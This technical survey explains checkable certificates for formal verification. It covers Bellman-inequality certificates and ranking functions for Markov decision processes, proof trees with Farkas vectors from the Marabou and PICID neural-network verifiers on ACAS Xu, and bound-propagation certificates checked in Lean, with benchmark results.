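where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. In the example, the numbers 0.03 for s0 and 0.25 for s1 pass, while 0.01 and 0.15 fail in both states:

| State | Number | After one Bellman step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0.03 | 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 | passes |
| s1 | 0.25 | the larger of 0.2 and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03, which is 0.2 | passes |
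| s0 | 0.01 | 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 | fails |
| s1 | 0.15 | the larger of 0.2 and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, which is 0.2 | fails |

The first pair proves that the risk from s0 is at most 0.03, and the true value is 0.02. Correct bounds can also fail the check. For example, 0.03 and 0.4 are both above the true risks of 0.02 and 0.2, but they fail because 0.1 × 0.4 is 0.04, which exceeds 0.03. Chatterjee and colleagues, who developed this form of certificate, point out that raising a single number can make a valid certificate invalid.

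### Why the numbers are upper bounds

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Within zero steps, the chance of reaching the bad state is 1 from the bad state and 0 from any other state, and the certificate's numbers are at least this high. Suppose they are at least as high as the greatest possible chances within n steps. Applying a Bellman step to those chances gives the chances for n + 1 steps. Raising the inputs of a Bellman step never lowers its outputs, so the new chances are no higher than the result of applying the step to the certificate. The check showed that this result is no higher than the certificate. The certificate's numbers are therefore upper bounds for any number of steps, so one pass over the model is enough even if it contains loops.

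Chatterjee and colleagues derive the result from a more general theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski. A fixed point is a list of numbers that a Bellman step leaves unchanged, and the true risks are the smallest fixed point. By the theorem, any list in which a Bellman step raises no number lies at or above the smallest fixed point. They use the same principle, called fixed-point induction, to get certificates for expected costs, such as the average fuel a vehicle uses before it arrives.

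### Why lower bounds need a ranking function

Lower bounds are useful too. A developer may want to prove that a robot finishes its task with at least a given probability, and a critic may want to prove that a system's worst-case risk is higher than the developer says. Reversing the check, so that it accepts any list of numbers that no Bellman step lowers, can give false lower bounds. Suppose every state in the example gets the number 1, including the safe state. Every average is then 1, so no Bellman step lowers any number. The reversed check would accept this list as proof that disaster is certain from every state, but the chance of disaster from the safe state is 0 because the system never leaves it.

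Such a list is a spurious fixed point. The reversed induction proves only that the numbers are at or below the largest fixed point, whereas the true risks are the smallest fixed point. Chatterjee and colleagues exclude spurious fixed points with a ranking function, which gives each state a rank that is either a whole number or infinity. The bad state has rank 0, and any other state with a finite rank must be able to move to a state of lower rank. A state can have a positive lower bound only if its rank is finite. The safe state cannot move to any other state, so its rank is infinite and its lower bound must be 0.

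For a lower bound on the highest risk, the ranking must also use only actions whose average is at least the number claimed. Suppose s1 has a third action, waiting, which leaves the system in s1. The numbers 0.1 for s0 and 1 for s1 then pass the reversed check, because waiting preserves the 1, although the highest risk from s0 is still 0.02. A ranking based on any path would miss this error, because there is a path from s1 to the bad state. Under the restricted ranking, waiting is the only action that supports the 1, and it never leaves s1, so s1 has infinite rank and the checker rejects the certificate. With the true values, 0.02 for s0 and 0.2 for s1, the first action supports the claim, so s1 has rank 1, s0 has rank 2, and the certificate passes.

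### How solvers find the numbers, and how they go wrong

A model checker is a program that computes such probabilities from a formal model. The most common method, value iteration, starts with 1 in the bad state and 0 everywhere else, then repeats the Bellman step until the numbers almost stop changing. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, note that this stopping rule can give arbitrarily wrong results. For example, a state might move to the bad state with probability one in ten million, to safety with the same probability, and otherwise stay where it is. Its true risk is one half. The first Bellman step raises the computed risk from 0 to 0.0000001, and a solver that stops when changes fall below 0.000001 will return that value. The certificate check rejects it because another Bellman step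 nearly doubles it.

Interval iteration avoids this by running a second sequence that starts from 1 and moves down. In the two-action example, the upper numbers for s0 and s1 go from (1, 1) to (0.1, 1), then to (0.1, 0.2), and finally to the exact values, (0.02, 0.2). Each pair is a valid certificate, so the solver can stop whenever the two sequences are close enough. The upper sequence may get stuck too high if a policy can stay forever within some set of states, called an end component, as it can by waiting in s1. The solver therefore first merges the states in each end component.

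This assumes exact arithmetic. The final pair has no slack, so the certificate fails if floating-point rounding lowers the number for s0 even in its last digit. Chatterjee and colleagues tried two remedies. Safe rounding rounds upper bounds up and lower bounds down. Smoothing mixes the old number into the new one at each step, which slows the iteration but makes rounding less likely to invalidate the certificate.

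### Certifying the benchmark results

In January 2025 Chatterjee and colleagues reported adding certificates to Storm, an established model checker. They used the modified Storm to formally certify reference results in the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set for the first time. In *The Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set*, Hartmanns, Klauck and colleagues describe it as a collection of 72 models, 25 of them MDPs, from areas such as communication protocols, planning and security. An error in its reference results could mislead the developers of other tools.

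The experiment covered 447 problems, most of them from the benchmark set. Each had to be small enough for Storm to build the model within five minutes. Storm then had 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory to find upper and lower bounds within about one part in a million of each other. *Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee et al., 2025), the conference version of the work, gives these counts:

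| Method | Valid certificate | Invalid certificate | No result in time or memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact policy iteration | 351 | 0 | 96 |
| Interval iteration, ordinary rounding | 171 | 225 | 51 |
| Interval iteration, safe rounding | 249 | 147 | 51 |
| Interval iteration, safe rounding and light smoothing | 338 | 44 | 65 |

Exact policy iteration improves a policy step by step and does all its arithmetic in fractions, so rounding cannot affect it. Even the tiniest violation makes a certificate invalid, so the answer behind an invalid certificate may still be close to correct. Between them, exact policy iteration and the last variant of interval iteration certified 396 of the 447 results.

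The exact method usually took at most twice as long when it also produced a certificate. The last variant of interval iteration typically took 1.5 to 4 times as long. Runs on models with up to 100,000 states usually finished in less than a minute, and runs on models with more than ten million usually timed out. The certificates also helped the researchers find bugs in their own additions to Storm.

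Storm checked the certificates in these counts, using exact fractions. Anyone who does not trust Storm can export the model and certificate to the separate checker, which the researchers proved correct in Isabelle/HOL. The checker finished within a few seconds on models with up to about 100,000 states, and usually within 30 seconds on those with up to a million, with much of that time spent reading the files. Adding this step to the exact method roughly doubled the total time, and some further problems ran out of time or memory. Others can repeat the work using the researchers' public *Artifact* (2025), which contains the proofs, the checker, the modified Storm and the original logs.

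Kohlen and colleagues instead proved a solver correct. Their Isabelle proof covers interval iteration from the mathematics down to low-level code with floating-point arithmetic, and the resulting program runs about as fast as leading unverified tools. Its users don't need a certificate for each answer, but they have to use that program, and outsiders have to trust that the developer ran it.

### The earlier Farkas certificates

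The Bellman check is one linear inequality for each state and action, so the duality of linear programs applies here too. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) uses duality to derive certificates for upper and lower bounds on both the highest and the lowest probability of reaching a bad state. For an upper bound on the highest probability, the certificate satisfies the same inequalities as the one above. For a lower bound on the highest probability, the certificate gives a number to each action in each state. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) interprets this number as how often a policy is expected to take that action.

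In the original example, these frequencies are 1 for the move out of s0, 0.1 for the first action in s1 and 0 for the second. The reader checks that the system leaves no state more often than it enters it, counting the start as one entry. The frequencies then prove a risk of at least 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. They also show where the risk comes from, because the states with nonzero frequencies form a part of the model that is enough to produce the claimed risk. Finding the smallest such part is NP-complete, even for models without loops or choices.

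Funke and colleagues assume that every policy eventually ends in one of two final states, one good and one bad. A model in which the system can wait forever breaks this assumption. Anyone using the certificates on such a model must first merge its end components, and a sceptic must check the merging too. The ranking functions of Chatterjee and colleagues make the merging unnecessary, and their certificates work for every finite MDP. Funke and colleagues also did not provide a checker that had been proved correct.

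Researchers have since extended Farkas certificates to harder questions. Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz handle questions about several goals at once, such as whether a policy can succeed with probability at least 0.9 while keeping the chance of an error below 0.2. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) covers requirements on behaviour that continues forever, such as returning to a charging station again and again. Baier, Cauquil and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games*, extend certificates for staying in a safe region to games in which a controller makes some choices and an adversary makes the others.

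### A language model as the policy

A bound over all policies can be far above the risk of the policy in use. If the system in the example always takes the second action in s1, the checker can ignore the first, and the numbers 0.006 and 0.056 pass the check. The bound falls from 0.03 to 0.006, but it now depends on the claim that the system always takes the second action in s1.

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) shows how to turn a language model's choices into a fixed policy. The tool describes the current state in a prompt, asks the language model for an action, and repeats this for every state the action can lead to. The model checker Storm then computes the exact probability of an outcome. In one task, the language model had to cross a four-by-four grid of ice without falling into a hole, and each move went in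 the intended direction only a third of the time. The small open models tested generally did worse than policies trained by reinforcement learning.

The tool does not inspect the network's internals, so a larger language model makes each query slower but does not itself add states. Recording the model's action in each state produces an MDP with one action per state, to which fixed-point certificates also apply. But the checker cannot verify that the language model chose the recorded actions. Confirming this would require querying the model again with the same prompts and random seeds. The user also supplies the programs that turn states into prompts and extract actions from replies, and a change to either program can change the policy.

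### What the checker takes as given

The Isabelle proof covers only the checking of a certificate against an MDP, not the software that builds the MDP from a higher-level description or the code that exports and reads the files. Even if all of this software is correct, the bound holds for the real system only if the MDP has the right states, transition probabilities and labels for bad states.

Developers usually have to estimate the probabilities. *ProbGuard* (2025), a method for monitoring language-model agents, learns a model from sampled runs and is designed to estimate each probability to within a chosen error ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. A certificate can remain valid despite small errors if its inequalities have slack. In the example, the numbers 0.03 and 0.25 still pass if the chance of moving from s0 to s1 is 0.12 instead of 0.1, because 0.12 × 0.25 is exactly 0.03. A checker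 could therefore test each inequality with the worst probabilities that the error margins allow. If the true chance is 0.2, the risk from s0 is 0.04, which exceeds the certified 0.03, but the certificate still passes when checked against the published model.

Missing states and actions are harder to allow for. ProbGuard lists only the states that appeared in the sampled runs, so a rare disaster may be missing. The bound over all policies also covers only the listed actions. If an agent in s1 discovers an unlisted action that leads to the bad state with probability 0.9, the risk from s0 rises to 0.09. The state must also include anything in the environment's past that affects what happens next. The proof allows for an agent that remembers earlier attempts, but not for a human supervisor who becomes less careful after many false alarms, unless the state records how many there have been.

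People decide which states are labeled bad. If the developer of a delivery robot labels collisions as bad and a blocked fire exit as safe, the certificate bounds the chance of a collision but not the chance of a blocked exit.

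## Proof trees for collision-avoidance networks

The certificate for a finite decision model lists one number for each state, but a neural network that takes distances, angles and speeds as inputs has far too many possible inputs to list. Researchers instead divide the inputs into cases according to which of the network's units are on, and use a Farkas vector to prove that each case contains no violation. They developed and tested much of this method on small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions.

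### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design used a very large table of advice, and engineers trained 45 neural networks to replace the table using far less memory. Each network handles a different combination of the previous advice and the time left before the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. It takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles that describe that aircraft's position and heading, and the speed of each aircraft. It returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

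The networks are tiny by current standards. Each has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, and researchers still use them to test verifiers. One property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one. Another requires that the score for "clear of conflict" stay below a fixed limit if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The first four properties apply to all 45 networks, which gives 180 combinations of property and network, and the other six each apply to one network. Early verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

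A verifier searches for a violation. In the first example, a violation is an input within the stated ranges of distance, angle and speed for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score of the five options or ties for it. These conditions are all linear inequalities, so the problem would be a linear program if not for the ReLU units.

### How Marabou searches

Isac and colleagues added proofs to the verifier Marabou, which gives each unit an input variable b and an output variable f. Marabou first drops the requirement that f = ReLU(b) and solves the remaining linear program. If this program has no solution, the network has no violation, because dropping a requirement cannot remove solutions. If Marabou finds a solution that also satisfies f = ReLU(b) for every unit, that solution is a real violation.

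Usually the solution breaks the requirement somewhere, for instance with b = −1 and f = 3. Marabou then picks a unit and splits the problem into an active case, which adds b ≥ 0 and f = b, and an inactive case, which adds b ≤ 0 and f = 0. It solves a linear program for each case and splits again where necessary, forming a tree. If every branch ends in a linear program with no solution, the answer is UNSAT, which means no input violates the property.

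The tree can double in size with each unit, so Marabou avoids splits where it can, mainly by tightening the bounds on units' inputs. If the bounds show that a unit's input must be positive, the unit is always active and needs no split.

### A proof tree for a toy network

Isac and colleagues illustrate the proof with a network that has two ReLU units in a row. The first unit receives b₁ = x₁ − x₂ and outputs f₁. The second receives b₂ = −2f₁ and outputs f₂, which is also the network's output y. The inputs satisfy 2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and the question is whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5.

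It can't. Since x₁ − x₂ is at least 1, the first unit outputs at least 1, the second receives at most −2, and the network always outputs 0. The proof tree has to establish this in a form that a simple program can check. It splits first on unit 1 and then, in the active case, on unit 2:

| Leaf | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | inactive | not split | b₁ ≤ 0, but x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 |
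| B | active | inactive | f₂ = 0, but y ≥ 0.25 |
| C | active | active | Farkas vector (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) |

In leaf C the linear program contains five equations:

1. x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0
2. −2f₁ − b₂ = 0
3. f₂ − y = 0
4. b₁ − f₁ = 0, because unit 1 is active
5. b₂ − f₂ = 0, because unit 2 is active

The Farkas vector holds one weight for each equation. Multiplying the equations by −2, 1, 0, −2 and 0 and adding them up cancels b₁ and f₁ and leaves

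−2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0.

But x₁ is at least 2, x₂ is at most 1, and b₂ is at least 0 because unit 2 is active. The left side is therefore at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2 and cannot equal 0, so leaf C contains no violation. A reader can repeat this calculation without knowing how Marabou chose the weights.

For any leaf, the checker adds up the weighted equations, substitutes the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative coefficient, and accepts the leaf if the total is below zero.

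### Where the weights come from

Marabou solves its linear programs with the simplex method, which repeatedly adds multiples of equations to one another. The modified version records, for each equation it derives, the weights that produce it from the original ones. It also keeps a vector for each variable's current upper bound and another for its lower bound. In leaf C these vectors develop as follows:

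| Bound | How it follows | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ ≥ 1 | equation 1 and the input ranges | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| f₁ ≥ 1 | the bound above and equation 4 | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| b₂ ≤ −2 | −2 times the vector above, plus equation 2 | (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) |

The last bound contradicts b₂ ≥ 0, and its vector is the proof. A single run can tighten bounds many thousands of times. Storing a proof for each step would exhaust memory, so Marabou overwrites a bound's vector whenever it finds a tighter bound. Each vector refers directly to the original equations, so the checker doesn't need the intermediate steps.

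Some bounds depend on the ReLU function itself, which no weighted sum of linear equations can express. For example, if a unit's output f is at most 5, so is its input b. Marabou records such a bound as a lemma. The lemma contains a Farkas vector, which proves f ≤ 5, and the name of the rule that derives b ≤ 5 from that bound. The checker permits only rules on a fixed list.

Lemmas can make splits unnecessary. In the toy network, b₁ ≥ 1, so unit 1 is always active. It follows that b₂ ≤ −2, so unit 2 is always inactive and its output is 0. This contradicts y ≥ 0.25, which completes the proof without any splits.

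### The checker's walk through the tree

The checker starts at the root and confirms that the equations, bounds and ReLU units stored there match the query. It then goes down one branch at a time, keeping a list of the equations and bounds that hold there. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the active and inactive cases of a unit in the network. At each lemma, it checks the Farkas vector and the rule, then adds the new bound to the list. At each leaf, it tests the Farkas vector against the list.

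If all these tests pass, the property holds. Any input puts every unit into one of its two cases, so a violating input would have to follow some path to a leaf, and the leaf's vector shows that no such input exists. The checker doesn't solve linear programs or choose where to split. It also doesn't need division, which reduces the risk of rounding errors.

### The first experiment

In 2022 Isac and colleagues ran the proof-producing version of Marabou on all 180 combinations of 45 networks and four properties. It returned UNSAT for 113. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, about 13,000 per proof, and 77 leaves failed the check. Every leaf passed for 97 of the 113 queries. Most of the other 16 had only a few failed leaves, but one had many, possibly because its equations contained very small coefficients.

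A leaf that fails the check may still contain no violation, since rounding can make a vector invalid even when the answer is right. The researchers passed the 77 leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver for formulas that mix logic and arithmetic. cvc5 uses sound arithmetic, and it confirmed in less than 20 seconds per leaf that none contained a violation. Solvers of this kind are far too slow for whole networks, but a leaf is much easier because the splits have already fixed many units.

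Producing proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking a proof usually took much less time than finding it. The true overhead was probably higher, since the researchers had to switch off the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs.

### A checker proved correct

The original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so a sceptic still has to trust its code and rounding. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote it in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so the proofs apply to the same code that runs. The new checker also uses exact arithmetic.

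They proved in Imandra that a leaf's linear program has no solution if its weights pass the test, that the two cases of a split cover every solution, and that each of Marabou's eight lemma rules for ReLU units is valid. The 2024 text left to future work the theorem that combines these results, which is that the query has no solution if the checker accepts the whole tree. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) say the published version gives a full proof of certificate correctness.

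The extra assurance makes checking much slower. On 90 queries about a network that steers a small robot, the C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof and the Imandra checker about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose for ease of reasoning, and expect other data structures to be faster. The Imandra checker also lacks support for some basic optimisations that verifiers use, which restricts it to small networks.

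### Smaller proofs

Proof size became an obstacle for the C++ version too. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) repeated the ACAS Xu test with 16 gigabytes of memory, and 57 of the 180 queries exceeded that limit. On the queries that every version of the program solved, the average proof contained about 302,000 vectors.

Many of these belonged to lemmas that the proof never used. Marabou stores each lemma as soon as it finds it, before it is clear whether the proof will need it. The new method waits until a branch ends in a contradiction and then works backwards. It finds the bounds that the leaf's vector relies on, the lemmas that supplied those bounds, the earlier lemmas that supported those, and so on. Marabou can delete everything else once it has finished with that part of the tree.

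A second step removes lemmas that the proof doesn't need, since the total at a leaf only has to be negative. Suppose the total is −2, and one of the lemmas behind it lowered a variable's upper bound from 1 to 0. If the variable has a coefficient of 1, dropping the lemma raises the total to −1, which is still negative, so the lemma can be removed. The program tries the lemmas with the smallest effect first and stops before the total reaches zero.

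Together, the two steps cut the average ACAS Xu proof to about 53,000 vectors and its checking time from 66 seconds to 8, while the search took 11% longer. Across six sets of networks, the researchers' preferred variant made proofs 37% to 82% smaller. The first step accounts for most of the reduction. Used alone, it increased the number of ACAS Xu queries that Marabou solved within five hours from 123 to 151, and no query ran out of memory.

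### PICID and a standard proof format

Marabou writes proofs in its own format, which only checkers written for Marabou can read. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that writes its proofs in Alethe, an existing format for solvers such as cvc5, so an independent program called Carcara can check them. Carcara has not been proved correct, but it is mature, is much smaller than the verifier, and uses exact arithmetic. Other software can translate Alethe proofs into Isabelle, which would further reduce the amount of software that must be trusted.

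Alethe also requires a weight for each bound in a contradiction, which Marabou's vectors don't provide. In leaf C of the toy network, the equations keep the weights −2, 1 and −2, and the bounds x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≤ 1 and b₂ ≥ 0 get the weights 2, 2 and 1. All the variables then cancel, leaving the contradiction −2 ≥ 0. PICID computes these weights with exact arithmetic.

PICID also uses proofs to speed up the search. It combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a solver for problems in pure logic, which keeps track of the combinations of active and inactive units left to try. When a branch ends in a contradiction, PICID uses the Farkas vector to identify which earlier splits led to it. The branch may have fixed twenty units, but if the contradiction depends only on unit 7 being active and unit 20 inactive, the solver never has to try that combination again. On queries without a violation, PICID was on average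 2.3 to 5 times as fast as a version of Marabou that also wrote Alethe proofs.

The researchers tested PICID on four sets of networks: ACAS Xu, CERSYVE (controllers with built-in safety conditions), SafeNLP (sentence classifiers) and MNIST_FC (classifiers of handwritten digits). With 16 processor cores, it gave 598 UNSAT answers:

| Networks | ReLU units | UNSAT answers | Valid proof | Proof with gaps | Invalid proof | Check not finished | No proof |
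|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 110 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| CERSYVE | 64–198 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| SafeNLP | 128 | 263 | 216 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| MNIST_FC | 512–1,024 | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Isac and colleagues report valid proofs in more than 99% of cases, counting only proofs whose check finished (527 of 532). The share is 88% of all UNSAT answers, because some checks ran out of time or memory and 54 answers had no proof.

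PICID gave one wrong answer, reporting that no violation existed for a CERSYVE query where Marabou had found one. The proof did not support this answer because it contained gaps. PICID tests each Farkas vector before writing it down and marks the step as a gap if the vector fails. The gaps in this proof showed which parts of the search might have gone wrong, probably through rounding. A user who looked only at the answer would have been misled, but Carcara reported that the proof was incomplete.

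Checking these detailed proofs is slow. For ACAS Xu, the 16-core version took about 10 minutes on average to reach an UNSAT answer, and Carcara, which ran on a single thread, took about 17 minutes to check the proof. A sceptic who checks the proof doesn't have to trust PICID's code, but in this case doesn't save any time.

### Proofs that list only the cases

The fastest verifiers don't produce Farkas vectors. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025), in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, designed a format that many of them could write with little extra effort, since most of them also search by splitting units. The proof lists only the leaves of the tree, each described by the units that the search fixed on the way there. In their example, a network with four ReLU units has a proof with four leaves:

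- unit 4 inactive
- unit 4 active, unit 2 inactive
- units 4, 2 and 1 active
- units 4 and 2 active, unit 1 inactive

The first leaf covers eight of the sixteen patterns. The checker confirms that the leaves form a complete tree. It then rebuilds the constraints for each leaf from the network file and uses Gurobi, a commercial solver, to test whether they have a solution. If no leaf's constraints have a solution, the checker accepts the proof.

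This format is compact and doesn't depend on how a verifier reached its conclusion at a leaf. Duong and colleagues added it to two leading verifiers and tested it on 400 problems and 16 networks, the largest of which has several thousand units and millions of parameters. The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for a leading verifier.

However, those 800 lines call the solver Gurobi, which is much larger and uses floating-point arithmetic. The argument that the checker is correct assumes that the solver is correct, and the authors suggest using several solvers to guard against errors. A Farkas vector removes this assumption because it proves that a leaf has no solution, and the reader can check that proof by adding and multiplying.

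The two groups report different results on speed. Duong and colleagues found that their checker clearly outperformed earlier ones. The PICID group compared its tool with NeuralSAT, one of the verifiers that write the shorter proofs, but could produce those proofs for only one set of networks, ACAS Xu. NeuralSAT was much better at verification, settling all 180 queries (135 UNSAT answers and 45 violations). But only 58 of the 135 UNSAT answers had a proof that passed its check, compared with 98 for PICID, and checking NeuralSAT's proofs took 47 minutes on average. This result is plausible because the short format leaves most of the computation to the checker, but it comes from one set of networks and one group's setup.

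### What the yearly competition shows

Since 2020, developers of verifiers have compared their programs at a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Seven programs completed the 2025 edition, which had 25 sets of problems. The networks ranged in size from a few hundred parameters to 138 million in VGGNet16, an image classifier. The winner, α,β-CROWN, and most of the other leading programs use graphics processors to compute bounds through the network, and split the problem into cases only when the bounds are too loose. These methods handle much larger networks than Marabou does, but they are harder to turn into detailed proofs.

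A program gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, but for most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance. A program that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. If the input does break the property, every program that answered UNSAT (no violation exists) was wrong. If every program wrongly answers UNSAT, however, nobody notices. Two sets of problems help to catch such errors. In one, every network has a violation that is hard to find by ordinary search. In the other, the designers built the networks from logical puzzles whose answers they already knew.

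Even a violating input can be ambiguous. In 2025 the organisers found inputs that broke a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. They therefore scored the main set of problems twice, once strictly and once allowing a tolerance of one in a million when checking violations. The counts of answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid violating input changed considerably:

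| Program | Strict | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The figure of 437 is weak evidence about verifiers in general because it comes from SobolBox, which samples inputs and searches near the most extreme results. Its developer describes its UNSAT answers as high-confidence but unsound. The smaller counts are more worrying because some belong to programs designed to give guarantees. The two programs missing from the table, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, had no such answers under either rule.

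α,β-CROWN answered UNSAT 1,493 times on the main set under the strict rule, and the rules did not require a proof for any of these answers. Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

Another approach is to prove the verifier itself correct, so that its answers need no separate proofs. Isac and colleagues mention one such verifier from 2026, the Rocq-NN-Roll prover, but it only handles networks with a few units.

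### From the network to the aircraft

Before its search begins, Marabou simplifies the query and tightens its bounds. Neither Marabou's own proofs nor PICID's cover this step, so the checker starts from the simplified query. If a preprocessing bug tightened a bound too far and excluded the only violating input, the checker could still accept the proof. In PICID's results, 54 answers have no proof because preprocessing settled those queries by itself.

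Proofs can grow exponentially with the number of units, and minimising a proof removes unused lemmas but not leaves. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose proving the property for a smaller network instead. Their method merges units whose outputs lie in similar ranges and widens the smaller network's outputs to allow for the error this causes. The certificate consists of a proof that the smaller network satisfies the property and a proof that its widened outputs always include those of the original. They had not yet implemented or tested the idea.

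The proofs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although an aircraft's computer would round.

Finally, each proof concerns one network and one property. A network that never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is approaching head-on could still advise turning the wrong way. In flight, the system issues a series of recommendations, and each one affects which of the 45 networks it consults next. Whether following them keeps two aircraft apart depends on how quickly the aircraft turn, how accurate the sensors are and what the other pilot does, none of which is in the proof trees.

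## Layer-by-layer bounds checked in Lean, and the arithmetic of the deployed network

The fastest verifiers use bound propagation to avoid the splits of a proof tree where they can. This method starts from limits on the network's inputs and computes limits on every unit, layer by layer, up to the output. If the limits on the output rule out a violation, the property holds. The list of limits is also a certificate, because a checker can confirm each entry from earlier ones. In 2026 researchers built such a checker in the proof assistant Lean.

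A proof of this kind is usually about an exported copy of the network that computes with exact numbers, so conversion errors or rounding can make the result false for the deployed network.

### Intervals and lines

A network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1.

The simplest form of bound propagation gives each unit an interval. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but twice the true maximum. The two ReLUs can't both output 1, because x and −x can't both equal 1, but the intervals don't represent how the units are related.

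CROWN, a method from 2018, bounds each unit with straight lines instead. If a ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 1, its output never exceeds (z + 1)/2, the line that meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. Therefore

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, and the bound is exact. For an input z between a negative number l and a positive number u, the line is u(z − l)/(u − l). A unit whose input range does not cross zero is always on or always off, so it needs no approximation.

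Loose bounds in one layer make the next layer's bounds looser. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(y − 1). Interval bounds only guarantee that y − 1 is at most 1, so they can't rule out an output of 1. Linear bounds guarantee that y − 1 is never positive, so the unit always outputs 0.

Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 can serve as a lower bound, because it stays on or below the ReLU. Slopes α₁ and α₂ for the two units in the example give y ≥ (α₁ − α₂)x. With equal slopes this is y ≥ 0, which is exact, but with slopes 1 and 0 it proves only that y is at least −1. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe how a variant named α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. The top two verifiers in the last two yearly competitions use α-CROWN. Every permitted slope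 gives a true bound, so a poor search makes the result weaker but never false.

When the final bounds are too loose to show whether a violation exists, the verifier still has to split on a unit.

### Bounds as a certificate

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a library for writing, running and verifying neural networks inside Lean. The library represents a network as a graph whose nodes are single operations, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU. It uses the same definition of the graph to run the network and to state theorems about it.

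A certificate lists bounds for every node. For the network above, its upper bounds would look like this:

| Node | Computed from | Interval | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | input | −1 to 1 | x |
| −x | x | −1 to 1 | −x |
| ReLU(x) | x | 0 to 1 | (x + 1)/2 |
| ReLU(−x) | −x | 0 to 1 | (1 − x)/2 |
| y | both ReLUs | 0 to 2 | 1 |

The checker goes through the nodes in order, confirming that each node's parents (the nodes that feed into it) came earlier and that the dimensions fit. It then recomputes the node's bounds from those of its parents and compares them with the certificate. If a certificate gave 0.5 as the upper bound on ReLU(−x), the checker would compute 1 and reject the certificate. An interval wider than the recomputed one is acceptable because it still contains every possible value. For lines, the checker rounds both versions to the same grid of numbers and requires them to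 match.

The last step is to confirm that the output bounds imply the property. For robustness, the lowest possible score of the predicted class must be higher than the highest possible score of every other class.

George and colleagues proved in Lean that this procedure is sound for intervals and a fixed list of operations. If the input lies in its stated range and every node's interval follows from its parents' intervals, then every value the network computes lies in its node's interval. The proof is by induction along the graph, in the same order as the checker.

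The checker does about as much work to recompute the bounds as the prover does in a single pass through the network. It saves time by skipping the search. An α-CROWN program repeats the pass each time it adjusts the slopes, while the checker only replays the pass with the final slopes.

### What the Lean checker has handled

The networks are small so far. The first classifies 8-by-8-pixel images of digits using a single linear layer with 64 inputs and 10 outputs, so it has no ReLUs. The property to certify is that the predicted digit stays the same if each pixel value changes by at most 0.02. The classifier labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318, taking 0.032 milliseconds per image on average.

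A harder test used 30 problems from MNIST_FC, the set of digit classifiers from the yearly competition that also appeared in the PICID experiments:

| Method | Where it ran | Proved safe | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.05 |
| CROWN | Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.60 |
| CROWN with imported slopes | Lean | 6 of 30 | 14.21 |
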